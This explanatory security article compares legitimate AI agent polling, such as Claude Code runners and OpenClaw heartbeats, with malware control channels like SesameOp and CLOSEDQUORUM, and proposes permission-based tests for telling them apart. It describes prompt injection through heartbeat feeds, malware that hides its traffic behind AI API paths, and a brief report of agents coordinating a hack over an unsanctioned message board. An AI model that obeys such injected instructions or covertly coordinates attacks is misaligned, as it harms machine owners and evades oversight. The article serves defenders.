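# Distinguishing legitimate AI agent polling from hostile remote instruction channels

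## How agents and malware collect instructions from a server

An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions for tools to carry out, such as editing a file or running a command. Many agents get their work by polling, which means repeatedly contacting a server to check for new tasks or messages. Much malware does the same. Once on someone else's computer, it checks in over a command and control (C2) channel, which the attacker uses to direct compromised machines and collect results. Security analysts call this recurring check-in a beacon.

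Checking where traffic goes is a less reliable way to detect intruders than it used to be. It helped because an office laptop has good reasons to contact a large software company and few to contact an unknown server. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company's incident responders found a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) that fetched its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for developers building on OpenAI's models. A firm whose own staff use that service would see its ordinary software connect to the same endpoint (network address).

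Both programs have an instruction channel: a path by which text or data from elsewhere comes to decide what a program does.

### Why the machine asks for work

Under HTTP, the protocol of the web, a client must send a request to get new information from a server. *Known Issues and Best Practices for the Use of Long Polling* (Loreto, Saint-Andre and colleagues, 2011) explains that a server "cannot initiate a connection with a client" or send it a response that the client never requested. Firewalls on typical office and home networks also block connections opened from outside but let machines inside connect outwards, so a machine can request work from a server without a firewall exception.

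Vendors correctly present outbound-only connections as a security benefit, because strangers can't connect to a machine with no open inbound port. GitHub requires only an outbound connection from its self-hosted runners, which are programs that build and test code on a customer's own machines. Buildkite, a competing build service, also requires only outbound connections, according to its *Network requirements*. Malware doesn't need an open inbound port either, since a beacon is also an outbound connection.

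A client can ask a server for instructions in several ways. In fixed-interval polling, which Loreto and colleagues call short polling, the client sends a request, gets an empty answer if nothing is waiting, pauses and tries again. If the interval is T seconds, a task that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 seconds on average, and the client makes 86,400/T requests a day. A ten-second interval means 8,640 requests a day and an average wait of five seconds, while a thirty-minute interval means 48 requests and an average wait of fifteen minutes.

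Long polling avoids most of that trade-off. The server holds the request open until it has something to deliver or a time limit runs out, and the client then sends the next request, usually at once. GitHub's runner holds each request for up to 50 seconds, which comes to about 1,700 requests on an idle day. But a service described as long polling may use much shorter connections, which could mislead a defender who expects them to last most of a minute. *Poll for Work*, the reference page for one of the AI company Anthropic's work queues, describes a long poll, yet the longest wait a client can request is 999 milliseconds, and by default the server answers immediately.

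With a held-open stream, the server never finishes its response. It sends each update as another piece of the same response, so the network carries one long connection with bursts of data. Loreto and colleagues note that a proxy between the server and the client may legitimately store a whole response before forwarding any of it, in which case a stream that never ends delivers nothing. Buildkite's current service hands out jobs by polling or by streaming, so the same product can produce either traffic pattern.

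### A legitimate cycle in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's machine, where it edits files and runs commands. Its Remote Control feature lets the developer continue a session from a phone or another computer.

The developer, who must sign in with a claude.ai account, starts the cycle by running the Remote Control command or by turning on automatic connection in advance. Claude Code then registers with the Anthropic API and polls for work, making only outbound HTTPS requests to api.anthropic.com. When the developer opens the session on a phone, Anthropic's server passes messages between the phone and the local session over a streaming connection. Commands run on the developer's machine, using its files and tools. The results go back through Anthropic, which stores the transcript (the developer's messages, the model's replies and the tool activity) so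 that every device shows the same conversation.

Claude Code does not let a settings file inside a code repository turn on automatic connection, so nobody can enable it on other people's machines by planting such a file. The channel also depends on a visible local process, and the session goes offline if the developer stops that process. When Claude Code runs as a standing server, it exits after roughly ten minutes without a network.

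Self-hosted environments apply the same idea to a whole organisation. Developers start sessions from a browser, phone or terminal, and the organisation's own machines execute them. The feature is in public beta and off by default. Anthropic documents the cycle in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. A developer starts a session and selects the organisation's environment. Anthropic places the session in that environment's queue.
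2. A runner, a program that the organisation operates inside its network, polls the queue at api.anthropic.com. It claims the session and holds a lease, a claim that expires unless the runner renews it.
3. The runner copies the code repository into a working directory and starts a child Claude Code process.
4. The child process does the work on the machine and streams events back over HTTPS. By default it also sends its requests to the language model to api.anthropic.com.
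5. The runner keeps polling, and each poll renews the lease. If the polls stop, the lease lapses after about 60 seconds and the server eventually offers the session to another runner.

The runner polls less regularly than the list suggests. Each request times out after ten seconds. After a failure, the runner retries within a second or two, then doubles the wait with each further failure, up to 20 seconds. It shortens the wait again when the lease is close to expiring. This variation in the interval between check-ins is called jitter, and here an ordinary network fault is enough to cause it.

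Anthropic says that a runner "executes arbitrary, model-directed code" on the customer's infrastructure. It does so for any member of the organisation and, in some configurations, for people in the connected Slack workspace who have no Claude account. Anthropic therefore tells operators to block all outbound traffic except to a short list of hosts, and to do so at their own network boundary because the product cannot enforce the restriction itself.

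A related product resembles a beacon even more closely. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the agent's reasoning runs on Anthropic's side, while a worker process on the customer's machine claims a work item, runs each tool call that the remote model requests and posts the result back. Like a beacon, the worker fetches commands from a remote server, executes them and returns the output.

### The heartbeat in OpenClaw

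Anthropic's documentation also calls the runner's poll a heartbeat, in the older engineering sense of a signal that a system is still running. In personal agents, a heartbeat is a recurring trigger that wakes the agent to run a list of routine checks. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine and connects a language model to messaging apps, files and the command line.

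OpenClaw sets the interval to 30 minutes by default, or to an hour for some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. When the timer fires, OpenClaw skips the run in some cases, such as when other work is in progress or the time is outside the hours the user has set for heartbeats. Otherwise it sends the model a standing prompt that begins, "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly." HEARTBEAT.md is a plain text file in the agent's workspace, and the sample version lists tasks such as quickly scanning inboxes for anything urgent. The model works through the list with its tools. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and OpenClaw discards the reply. Otherwise the model writes an alert, which reaches the user's messaging app only if the user has chosen a destination.

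A heartbeat runs on a local timer and becomes polling only when an item on the list sends the agent to an outside source. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, gives 30 minutes to four hours as the typical range for such checks. The file can give each task its own interval, such as 30 minutes for mail and two hours for the calendar, so successive heartbeats can contact different services and the traffic need not repeat exactly. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the prompt in Hermes, another agent, fires only once the interval has elapsed and the session is idle, so its timing depends on how busy the user is.

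In OpenClaw, the contents of HEARTBEAT.md become part of the agent's instructions at the next heartbeat, so the file matters as much as the timer. The agent can rewrite the file when the user asks, and the user can also tell it to do so whenever the list goes stale.

### The beacon, step by step

A beacon goes through a similar cycle. The malware wakes, contacts a server, collects any waiting command, runs it, sends back the output and waits. In SesameOp the server was a relay, a legitimate service that stores or forwards messages between two parties who never connect directly. Microsoft says the backdoor fetched its commands from the Assistants API. PromptRiskDB's *SesameOp*, an unofficial case record, adds that the malware sent encrypted results out through the same service.

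| Step | Claude Code runner | OpenClaw heartbeat | Beacon, as in SesameOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The organisation installs and registers it | The user installs it | An intruder installs it without the owner's consent |
| Trigger | Continuous poll loop | Local timer, 30 minutes by default | The malware's own schedule |
| Contact | api.anthropic.com | The model's provider, plus any source on the checklist | OpenAI's Assistants API |
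| What comes back | A session that someone with access queued | Mail, posts or pages, and the model's decision about them | The attacker's command |
| Local execution | Child Claude Code process | The agent's tools | The malware runs the command |
| Results | Event stream to Anthropic | An alert to the user, or nothing | Encrypted output to the attacker |

Agents and malware contact a server and execute what they fetch in much the same way. They differ in who installed the program, who wrote the instructions it fetched and who receives the output. A recording of network traffic doesn't show any of these directly.

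### What each observer can see

A network observer can see only the address, time and size of encrypted traffic, unless the organisation decrypts it at its own proxy. In a self-hosted environment, the polls, the event stream and, by default, the model requests all go to one host, so the address does not distinguish a request for work from a request to the model. Size is also a weak guide to a request's purpose. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat carrying the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. One setting can therefore shrink the recurring request by a factor of twenty or more without changing its purpose.

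On the machine, an investigator can see which process made the connection, which files it touched and which child processes it started. For a Claude Code runner, they should see a repository checkout followed by a child Claude Code process. The runner also publishes the time since its last successful poll, a count of failed polls and its session numbers. Its basic health check reports success as long as the process is alive, even when polling has failed, so operators have to watch the time since the last successful poll. The published figures cover only runners the operator already knows about, so they will not reveal a program that nobody registered.

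The service provider knows the account and, in most of these products, the content. Anthropic holds the transcripts of Remote Control and self-hosted sessions. It also counts the workers polling its sandbox queues and can record an identifier for each. GitHub keeps a register of self-hosted runners and deletes any that has not connected for more than 14 days. The provider cannot observe the machine directly, so it learns what a command did only from what the program sends back. If that output is encrypted, as in SesameOp, the provider may learn very little.

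An agent's log can connect text the agent read to the action that followed, which is hard to reconstruct from other sources. Malware seldom leaves a comparable record. OpenClaw's chat history hides heartbeat prompts and the replies that report nothing, but the underlying session transcript can still contain them. An agent with broad file access may be able to alter a log on the same machine, so a copy stored elsewhere is more reliable.

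### Three situations behind similar traffic

SesameOp is malware that collects an attacker's orders through an AI service. Nobody with authority over the machine approved the program. It connects to the AI company's real address, and its traffic may look like that of any developer's tool. An investigator with access to the machine has a good chance of detecting it, because the process has no legitimate reason to be there.

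A legitimate agent receiving hostile instructions is harder to spot because the owner installed it, it uses the owner's account and its schedule is normal. In a prompt injection attack, someone with no right to direct the agent gets it to obey text placed in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. Irregular describes the feed of Moltbook, a social network for agents that OpenClaw users add to their heartbeat list, as an "unauthenticated control plane". An intruder can also direct the agent without injected text, by taking over the owner's account and steering a Remote Control session.

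Most agent traffic presumably consists of legitimate agents receiving legitimate instructions. Some of it looks alarming out of context, such as a runner that executes code at three in the morning because a colleague in another time zone queued a session, or an agent that contacts a series of unrelated websites because its checklist requires it. Identifying the program rules out malware but does not show whether the agent has received a hostile message or a proper one, since it runs the same process under the same account in both cases. Until the agent acts on the message, the only difference may be who wrote it.

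## What makes an instruction channel legitimate or hostile

Both agents and malware receive remote instructions, check in on a schedule and execute code locally, so none of these behaviors makes an instruction channel hostile. A program's ability to replace its own code doesn't either. GitHub's runner does this by default whenever a new version appears, according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*.

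Combining these features doesn't reliably separate legitimate channels from hostile ones either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which studies AI agents that employees run without approval, argues that every agent has a behavioural twin, a program with the same observable behaviour that differs only in its identity or that of the service it contacts. Like agents, software installers and administrators' scripts hold connections to remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis therefore identify the software and the service, which helps to tell an agent from an ordinary program. This helps less in telling a hostile channel from a legitimate one, because an attacker can connect the genuine program to the genuine service, as attackers did with GitHub's runner in November 2025. Their runner differed from a legitimate one in who had set it up and whose commands it ran.

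### Four conditions

A workable definition therefore has to rest on permission. An instruction channel is legitimate, for a given message, if four conditions hold:

1. Someone entitled to do so enabled the polling program.
2. The message comes from someone entitled to instruct it.
3. The message is intact and current.
4. The action lies within what that person may order.

"Entitled" means having permission from whoever owns the machine and the data on it. On a company laptop that is the company, so an employee who is able to install a program may still not be entitled to. The permission must cover the source of the instructions as well as the program. For example, permission to run GitHub's runner for one repository (a project's store of code) doesn't extend to every repository on GitHub.

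The second condition is about a person or organisation, but software can check only a stand-in, usually an account or a token (a string of characters that gives its holder an account's access). Authentication identifies the party or account at the other end, and authorisation establishes that an identified party may give a particular order. A system can perform both checks correctly and still take orders from someone who has stolen a valid token.

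The third condition covers delay as well as tampering. An instruction to install version 4 of a program may be proper when sent but harmful when it arrives, if the sender has since found a fault in version 4 and withdrawn it. Expiry rules limit this risk. For example, GitHub returns a job to the queue if the chosen runner doesn't pick it up within 60 seconds, and a job that has queued for more than 24 hours fails.

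The fourth condition applies to the action, however the message is worded. This matters more for agents than for older software, because a build runner executes commands that someone wrote, while an agent often receives a goal and its language model chooses the commands. If a manager who is authorized to order a cleanup of a shared drive does so, and the agent deletes the backups, the action is improper even though the message was proper.

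A defender can check the first condition once for each program and source, but has to check the other three for every message, because a channel that has carried many legitimate jobs can still carry a hostile one.

### Hostile, unapproved and unwise

A channel is hostile when someone deliberately uses it against the interests of the machine's owner. A channel can fail a condition without being hostile. For example, a colleague using an unapproved tool may only need a conversation, whereas an intruder calls for an incident response.

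An employee who installs a personal agent on a work laptop to sort mail every half hour fails the first condition but means no harm. Canale and Soulis describe unapproved workplace technology, or shadow IT, as "mostly well-intentioned", since employees adopt it to get their work done. They cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Many of these people are presumably just avoiding a rebuke, so concealment is weak evidence of an attack.

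Canale and Soulis also cite a study of 27 unapproved systems that organisations had found in use. The organisations phased some out, replaced others and kept the rest under the management of the IT department or a business unit. Keeping a system meets the first condition, because someone entitled to approve the program now does so, but such approval could not make an intruder's backdoor legitimate.

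The employee's agent can be unsafe even if the employee means well. It may send customer data to a provider that has no contract with the company, and it is open to prompt injection without the monitoring an approved agent might have.

Other channels meet all four conditions and still leave the owner exposed. A common example is a self-hosted runner attached to a public repository. *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors* (Pellitteri and Lo Prete, 2026) advises against ever doing this, because anyone who can copy the repository and propose a change could run code on the machine. The arrangement is unwise even though it is authorised and every job may be proper until somebody abuses it.

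If a stranger then submits code that steals passwords, the fourth condition fails. The owner invited outsiders to have their code tested but didn't entitle them to the machine's secrets. Leaving access open doesn't authorise every use of it. If it did, many successful intrusions would be legitimate, since intruders routinely rely on access that an owner left open by mistake.

GitHub recommends ephemeral runners for organisations that add and remove runners automatically. GitHub gives each ephemeral runner one job and then removes its registration, after which the owner's automation can wipe the runner. This limits what a bad job can leave behind for the next one, but the bad job still runs.

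### A remote session driven from a stolen account

Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's Remote Control, and a thief signs in to the developer's account and types instructions from another computer. The developer enabled the program, and the thief's messages arrive intact and promptly. The second condition fails because the thief is using the right account but isn't the developer.

Such a theft is hard to detect from the commands alone, because the thief may ask only for things the developer might have asked for, such as a search through a code repository. The provider's record of which device signed in, and from where, is probably better evidence than anything on the machine. Stopping the local process doesn't end the thief's access to the account, which lasts until the developer or the provider revokes it.

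Attackers already use stolen credentials this way on developer platforms. MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes a worm (self-spreading malware) that used stolen GitHub access tokens to get into victims' accounts.

### A genuine GitHub runner registered by an attacker

Shai-Hulud spreads through code repositories and through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Security researchers first reported it in September 2025. A second wave, which began on 24 November 2025, also installed GitHub's own runner on victims' machines.

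Microsoft found that attackers had altered hundreds of public packages so that malicious code ran during installation, before any tests or security checks. The code downloaded the runner, created a GitHub repository and configured the runner under the name SHA1Hulud. Pellitteri and Lo Prete, of the security company Sysdig, give the same date and runner name, and much the same sequence. They add that the attackers' orders were to arrive as discussion posts in that repository. MITRE ATT&CK lists the stolen tokens and a malicious workflow (a file that sets out jobs for a runner), but doesn't mention the runner.

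The evidence that the worm installed the runner is therefore good, but there is less evidence about how much the attackers then used it. Microsoft says the attackers used the registered machines to gather credentials. Pellitteri and Lo Prete call the runner a command-and-control channel, but the commands they show passing through it are harmless ones from their own demonstration. Neither account gives the number of machines that received commands this way.

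A defender watching the network would have seen little wrong. The program was GitHub's official release, the token was valid and the runner's traffic went to github.com. GitHub requires a token with particular permissions to register a runner through its API, and the worm looked for stolen tokens that had them, so GitHub's check worked as designed. The first condition failed because nobody with the authority to do so had registered that machine as a runner for that repository, and the second failed because the attackers wrote the orders.

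Other evidence was more useful. Microsoft says its customers received an alert about the destruction of hidden files when the campaign began. The runner sat in a hidden directory on the machine under a conspicuous name, although another attacker could easily pick a less noticeable one. Pellitteri and Lo Prete also advise organisations to check GitHub's list of runners and its audit log of registrations for unapproved entries.

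That check has to cover more than the organisation's own list of runners. The worm created its repository under the account whose token it had stolen, so the runner could belong to a developer's personal account and never appear on the company's list. Ephemeral runners would not have prevented the attack, because the attackers chose how to configure their own runner. If the stolen token had lacked permission to register runners, this part of the attack would have failed, although the worm could still have stolen other credentials.

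### Remote-management software installed by an intruder

Defenders faced the same problem before AI agents became common. Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software lets an IT department or a contractor watch and control machines from a distance. Intruders want the same abilities, and they can get them from the genuine product without writing malware.

*Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and a third partner, describes a campaign against staff of US federal agencies. From at least June 2022, criminals sent emails that appeared to come from a help desk. Recipients who followed a link, or who called the number in the email and did as they were told, reached a site that downloaded a program. The program then fetched genuine copies of AnyDesk and ScreenConnect, two RMM products,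 set to connect to the criminals' server.

The criminals used that connection for a refund scam. They persuaded the victim to log in to a bank account, altered the balance on the screen to show an excessive refund and asked for the difference back.

The first condition fails here, even though the employees started the download themselves. They were deceived about who would control the machine, and a federal employee presumably can't give strangers control of a government computer anyway. The second condition also fails, because the criminals had no right to give orders.

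According to CISA, RMM software generally doesn't trigger antivirus tools. These copies ran as portable programs, which need no installation or administrator rights, so controls that block unapproved installations could miss them. CISA found the campaign in October 2022 by reviewing past data from the government's intrusion detection system with the help of outside reports. The first signs CISA lists are a phishing email that led an employee to a malicious web address, and traffic between a federal network and a similar address.

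The same software can meet the first condition but fail the second. Many organisations hire a managed service provider, a company that looks after its customers' computers, often with RMM tools. CISA warns that attackers target these providers to reach their customers. If an attack succeeds, an intruder can send orders through the provider's system, even though the customer approved both the software and the provider. The customer would then need to suspend a trusted supplier's access, whereas the federal agencies needed to remove a program that should never have run.

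Attackers still use this method. CIS's *Dual-RMM Phishing and PowerShell RAT Campaign Hits SLTTs* describes a phishing campaign, active in 2026, that targeted recipients including an employee of a US state or local government body. The attackers install redundant RMM tools to keep their access, so a defender who removes one should look for a second. CISA, the FBI and the US health department also warn that the criminals behind Medusa ransomware may use RMM software to move from machine to machine inside a network.

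### A platform owner who changes the instructions

A channel can also become illegitimate without a break-in. Suppose a user adds a line to an agent's heartbeat list telling it to fetch a web page every few hours and follow the instructions on it. For months the page contains instructions to read new posts. Then the site's owner adds an instruction to upload the user's contacts. Users who connect an agent to a site such as Moltbook may take on this kind of risk.

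The first three conditions still hold. The user enabled the polling, the page comes from the owner whose instructions the user agreed to follow, and the agent receives the latest version unaltered. The fourth condition fails because the user let the owner direct how the agent reads posts, but didn't agree to it uploading contacts. A digital signature on the page wouldn't help, since the owner could validly sign the new version too.

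Some later changes fall within what the user accepted. GitHub, for example, documents its runner's automatic updates and lets operators turn them off. If an operator then doesn't install a new version within 30 days, GitHub stops sending jobs to that runner. An operator who objects to an update therefore loses the service but keeps control of the machine.

Disputes are likely when a site's terms let its owner change anything at any time. Few users who accept such a term could say what they have agreed to, so it is a poor guide to what the owner may tell the agent to do. It is safer for the agent to follow a saved copy of the page until the user has reviewed the new version, though this delays useful changes and requires the user to review them.

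Agents can also create an unauthorised channel without any outside attacker. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Recording who is entitled to what

The main objection to the four conditions is that they depend on facts that organisations often haven't recorded and that no one can read from traffic. An inventory of installed products may not help, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, as Canale and Soulis point out. They also cite an IBM study of breached organisations, only 37% of which had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use of it. Without a policy, it may be unclear who was entitled to enable a channel, and people may decide that after an incident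 in whatever way suits them.

The objection is right about traffic, but an organisation can record entitlement before the traffic starts. A useful entry lists the program and its machine, who approved it, the account or repository it polls, who may instruct it, what actions they may order, and a review date. For example, an entry might state that one build machine runs GitHub's runner for the payments repository, that the payments team may queue jobs, and that those jobs may run tests but not release software to customers. If a runner on that machine served an unknown repository, it would contradict the entry, even though its traffic also went to github.com.

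CISA takes this approach to RMM software. It advises organisations to audit their remote-access tools, identify the ones they have authorised and block the rest, including portable copies. It also recommends that authorised tools work only from inside the network, over an approved remote-access route such as a virtual private network. Part of the entitlement is then visible in traffic, because a session that arrives by any other route breaks the rule no matter who started it. Pellitteri and Lo Prete recommend something similar for GitHub, where an organisation can put its runners into groups and limit which repositories may use each group.

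A record of approvals can't show that a thief is using an approved account, and it goes out of date when people change jobs or projects. Anyone who can alter it can also approve their own program, so an agent shouldn't have write access to the record that governs it. A missing entry shows only that nobody recorded an approval. Since many employees use AI without telling their employer, a defender who discovers an unlisted agent should find out who installed it and whose instructions it follows before calling it hostile.

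## Malware that uses AI services as its control channel

Malware that contacts an AI service doesn't necessarily use a language model. SesameOp, the backdoor that connected to OpenAI's real endpoint, used the service only to store and collect messages. Other malware imitates the web address of an AI service without contacting one. In September 2026 the security company Cisco Talos described a program that uses commercial models to choose its next action. These differences determine who holds the evidence and who can shut the channel down.

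### SesameOp and OpenAI's message store

Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp while investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had already been inside the network for several months. The responders had uncovered a set of internal web shells, which are small programs on a web server that run an intruder's commands. The web shells received commands from other malicious processes. The attackers ran those processes inside genuine Visual Studio utilities, Microsoft's tools for software developers, by making the utilities load malicious libraries (files of code that a program loads as it runs).

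The attackers still needed a way to send commands in from outside. The responders searched other Visual Studio utilities for unusual libraries and found more files, one of which was SesameOp. They therefore found it through the libraries the developer tools had loaded, not through a connection to OpenAI.

Traffic records would probably have been a poor place to start looking for SesameOp. It ran inside another program, so a log that matched connections to programs would have shown the host contacting OpenAI. If the host was a developer's utility, few analysts would have found that odd. The list of loaded libraries was better evidence, because a genuine copy of the utility has no reason to load an unknown library.

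The Assistants API let developers set up assistants, which combined a model with instructions and tools, and keep conversations on OpenAI's servers. The SesameOp malware used the API only for storage. The attackers left commands in encrypted messages, and a label on each record showed whether the malware should wait, had a command to run or had posted a result. One of its components had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but SesameOp wasn't an agent because no language model chose its actions.

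The attackers could also change how long the malware waited between check-ins by leaving a new value in a message, so an investigator who learned one interval could not rely on it to find the next infected machine. The malware deleted each order after reading it, so the account would have held only an incomplete history at any moment. It did leave records containing the infected machine's encoded name, which might have helped OpenAI identify other victims. Microsoft doesn't say how many there were.

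Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key (a token that identifies the account making a request) and the associated account, both of which the companies believe the attacker had used. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used OpenAI's models. The malware contained a fixed key, so disabling that key would have cut off every copy that relied on it. It would not have removed the web shells or altered developer tools from the victim's network, so the responders' work on the machines mattered more than closing the account.

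Microsoft says that SesameOp used features that worked as designed, not a vulnerability or misconfiguration, so no software patch could have prevented this use of the service. Among other measures, Microsoft recommends using firewalls and proxies to limit unauthorised access to outside services. If a company lets only certain machines reach OpenAI, malware on the other machines can't collect commands there, but a developer's machine would probably be on the permitted list. Allowing only the company's own OpenAI account would be more precise, because SesameOp came with its own API key.

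Microsoft also lists an alert in its security software for the technique that loaded the malicious library, and warns that unrelated activity can trigger it. Because the alert doesn't depend on the control channel, it could have caught the same intruders even if their malware had fetched its commands from an ordinary server.

### After the Assistants API closed

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. The version of SesameOp that Microsoft described can therefore no longer collect commands, even with a new API key.

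Old logs are still worth searching because an intruder who used SesameOp before the closure may have left other ways in. A program that still calls the retired service is also worth checking, although it is most likely an ordinary application that nobody has updated.

The closure ended one implementation, but the general method is still available. OpenAI's replacement for stored conversation threads also keeps its contents on OpenAI's servers, and any other service that holds data for its customers could be used in the same way. One difference is that developers can create the replacement for assistants only through OpenAI's dashboard, whereas SesameOp created its records automatically from the victim's machine. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reports a successor to SesameOp on the newer services.

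### Imitations of an AI service

*What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025) describes malware that, unlike SesameOp, only appeared to contact an AI service. The security company Akamai, where Gilvarg works, first published the analysis on 18 November 2025.

The malware disguised its requests by using a familiar path, the part of a web address that follows the domain name. The path was /v1/chat/completions, which OpenAI introduced for requests to its chat models. Many other providers copied it so that the same software could work with their models. The malware sent its requests to a domain belonging to Tencent Cloud, where customers can run small programs of their own. The program at that address was the attackers' command server.

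A genuine request to such a service normally carries an API key, a model name and a list of messages. The malware's requests contained only a block of encoded text, and the replies it expected didn't follow the normal format either. Gilvarg compared the requests with traffic to 151 endpoints that Akamai's customers use. No formal standard governs the path, and some services use different field names, but all the genuine conversations resembled the usual format.

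Defenders can use this comparison as a test, but it has limits. The 151 endpoints come from one company's customers, so a legitimate but unusual private service could fail the test, and a more careful imitation might pass it. The defender must also be able to read the request. Without decryption, a network observer sees a Tencent domain but no path, so the disguise has no effect. An observer who can decrypt the request sees the false path but also the missing fields. The disguise works best against a defender who logs web addresses but doesn't inspect the contents of requests.

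The false path did little to expose the malware. Gilvarg was looking for malware that used language models and found a file that VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, already marked as malicious. The file also matched several existing detection rules.

The malware used the AI-like Tencent domain only as a fallback, when it could not reach a numerical IP address. Akamai found older variants from May and September 2025 that had similar commands but used a different server. These findings suggest that somebody added the AI-like domain to an established remote-access tool, rather than designing the malware around AI.

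The malware's traffic went to the attackers' program on Tencent Cloud, so Gilvarg's conclusion overstates the finding when it says that the attackers hid their data in traffic bound for legitimate language-model services. Gilvarg accepts that a model could in theory have been running at that address, but judges that the purpose was camouflage and presents the attackers' motive as speculation.

A company can usually block one unknown Tencent address without affecting its staff's AI tools, whereas blocking the endpoint that SesameOp used would also have stopped the company's own software from reaching OpenAI. However, because SesameOp used the genuine service, OpenAI could examine the account and close it. When malware uses an imitation, no AI company has any record of the traffic, so the defender has to ask the cloud host for help.

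An attacker who targeted a dental clinic may also have imitated traffic to AI services. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) summarises research by the security company TrendAI on the attacker's botnet, the group of machines under the attacker's control. The attacker controlled eight of the clinic's computers and gained access to its dental database. In the botnet's final version, the machines checked in every five seconds to collect and run commands, using paths that began with /api/v1. TrendAI's researchers thought the attacker probably chose these paths to blend in with traffic to OpenAI-compatible services.

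That inference is weaker than Akamai's. Many web services unrelated to AI use paths of this form, so the choice may just reflect habit. The path would also have done little to disguise the traffic in this setting. Each machine checked in every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, and a dental clinic presumably has little software that calls an AI service at that rate through the night.

Firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the botnet's earlier connections, so the attacker rebuilt it on 23 March 2026. The first move to the new server took six minutes. Blocking a server's address therefore gains defenders very little time unless someone also cleans the infected machines. TrendAI reconstructed the operation from about a month of logs of the attacker's working sessions, which few defenders will ever have.

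### Malware that asks a model what to do

As far as the researchers could tell, none of the malware described so far got its orders from a language model. The clinic's attacker used an AI agent, Google's Gemini CLI, to build and manage the botnet, but the infected machines collected commands from the attacker's server. LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025, by contrast sent requests to a language model available through Hugging Face, and the model wrote commands for the malware to run on the victim's machine. The attackers still decided what to ask for. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) calls LAMEHUG the earliest known malware with AI built in.

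CLOSEDQUORUM also lets AI models choose its actions. In *The Closed Quorum*, written for Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) describes it as an implant, meaning malware that stays on a machine to do an attacker's work. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and Fetterman believes it is the first publicly documented Windows implant that models direct in this way.

The program can consult up to four commercial models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Al Bayan's *لا تحتاج إلى هاكر.. برمجية خبيثة تستعين بـ4 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للهجوم*, an Arabic newspaper report on the research, says that it sends them information about the infected machine. It then asks each one to choose from a fixed list of actions, such as stealing data, inserting code into another program or keeping the malware on the machine. The malware carries out the action that the most models choose, and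 breaks ties by following DeepSeek's answer first, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's.

No person sends each order, and the attacker doesn't need a command server, but people still made the decisions that matter. The developer wrote the list of actions and the request to the models, and whoever put the program on a machine chose the victim. None of them had the machine owner's permission. The channel is therefore hostile in the same way as SesameOp's, even though a commercial model generates each message in response to a customer's request.

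The program is also less independent than "autonomous" in Talos's headline suggests. It accepts only the actions its developer built in, so the models can't invent a new kind of attack. Older malware could already work through a fixed sequence without an operator, and the models add the ability to choose an order that suits the machine. Fetterman argues that attackers are then no longer limited by their need to sleep or by how many victims they can watch at once. This is plausible, but CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't yet provide evidence for it.

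Talos's sample contained placeholders instead of working API keys, and a dummy address for sending back results. The researchers could tell from the code how the voting was meant to work, but they never observed a complete run or confirmed that anyone had used the program against a victim. Clues in the file linked its developer to criminal forum posts about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards, so the program is unlikely to be an academic exercise. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, the researchers think the developer meant to supply it to other criminals, with each buyer's own keys added when the program is built. Talos calls it "an early and limited example".

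If someone did deploy a working copy, the defender would have no attacker-run command server to block or seize. The models' decisions and the stolen data would go to the attacker through Discord, a chat service. SC Media reports that the researchers consider domain blocking impractical because companies use these services legitimately, and that they recommend looking for combinations of suspicious behaviour.

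That is probably too pessimistic for some companies. A company that has approved only Gemini could block the other three model providers with little disruption. The malware could still run using Gemini alone, but the firewall would log attempts to reach the blocked providers. A company that doesn't need Discord could block it too, which would cut off the malware's route for sending out stolen data.

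The model providers are also better placed to detect CLOSEDQUORUM than OpenAI was to detect SesameOp. SesameOp encrypted its messages, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM has to describe its situation in words that a model can process, and its request openly casts the model as a malware strategist. A provider that checks requests for abuse has a fair chance of noticing this. Talos says that refusals by the models, rate limits, malformed answers and account closures could slow or stop the program. Using several providers partly offsets these problems, since the malware can still query the others when one becomes unavailable.

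Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a tool that searches information about files for signs of built-in AI. These signs include prompts, the addresses of model providers and text meant to mislead AI systems that analyse malware. CAIRN sorts its results by the strength of the evidence. The lowest level means only that a file contains AI-related text, which many harmless programs also contain. The next level requires a combination of signs that the AI features work, and the highest is for confirmed, named malware families. Analysts can use CAIRN without downloading or running the malware.

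This method suits programs like CLOSEDQUORUM, which must carry their requests and the providers' addresses with them. A defender can't use it to determine whether such a program is active on the company's network or how common these programs are in real attacks. Counting samples doesn't establish how common they are because a collection of files can include experiments nobody ever used. Al Bayan reports that Talos found about 20 further samples of AI-linked malware while developing and testing CAIRN, and that the researchers consider the field still early and largely experimental.

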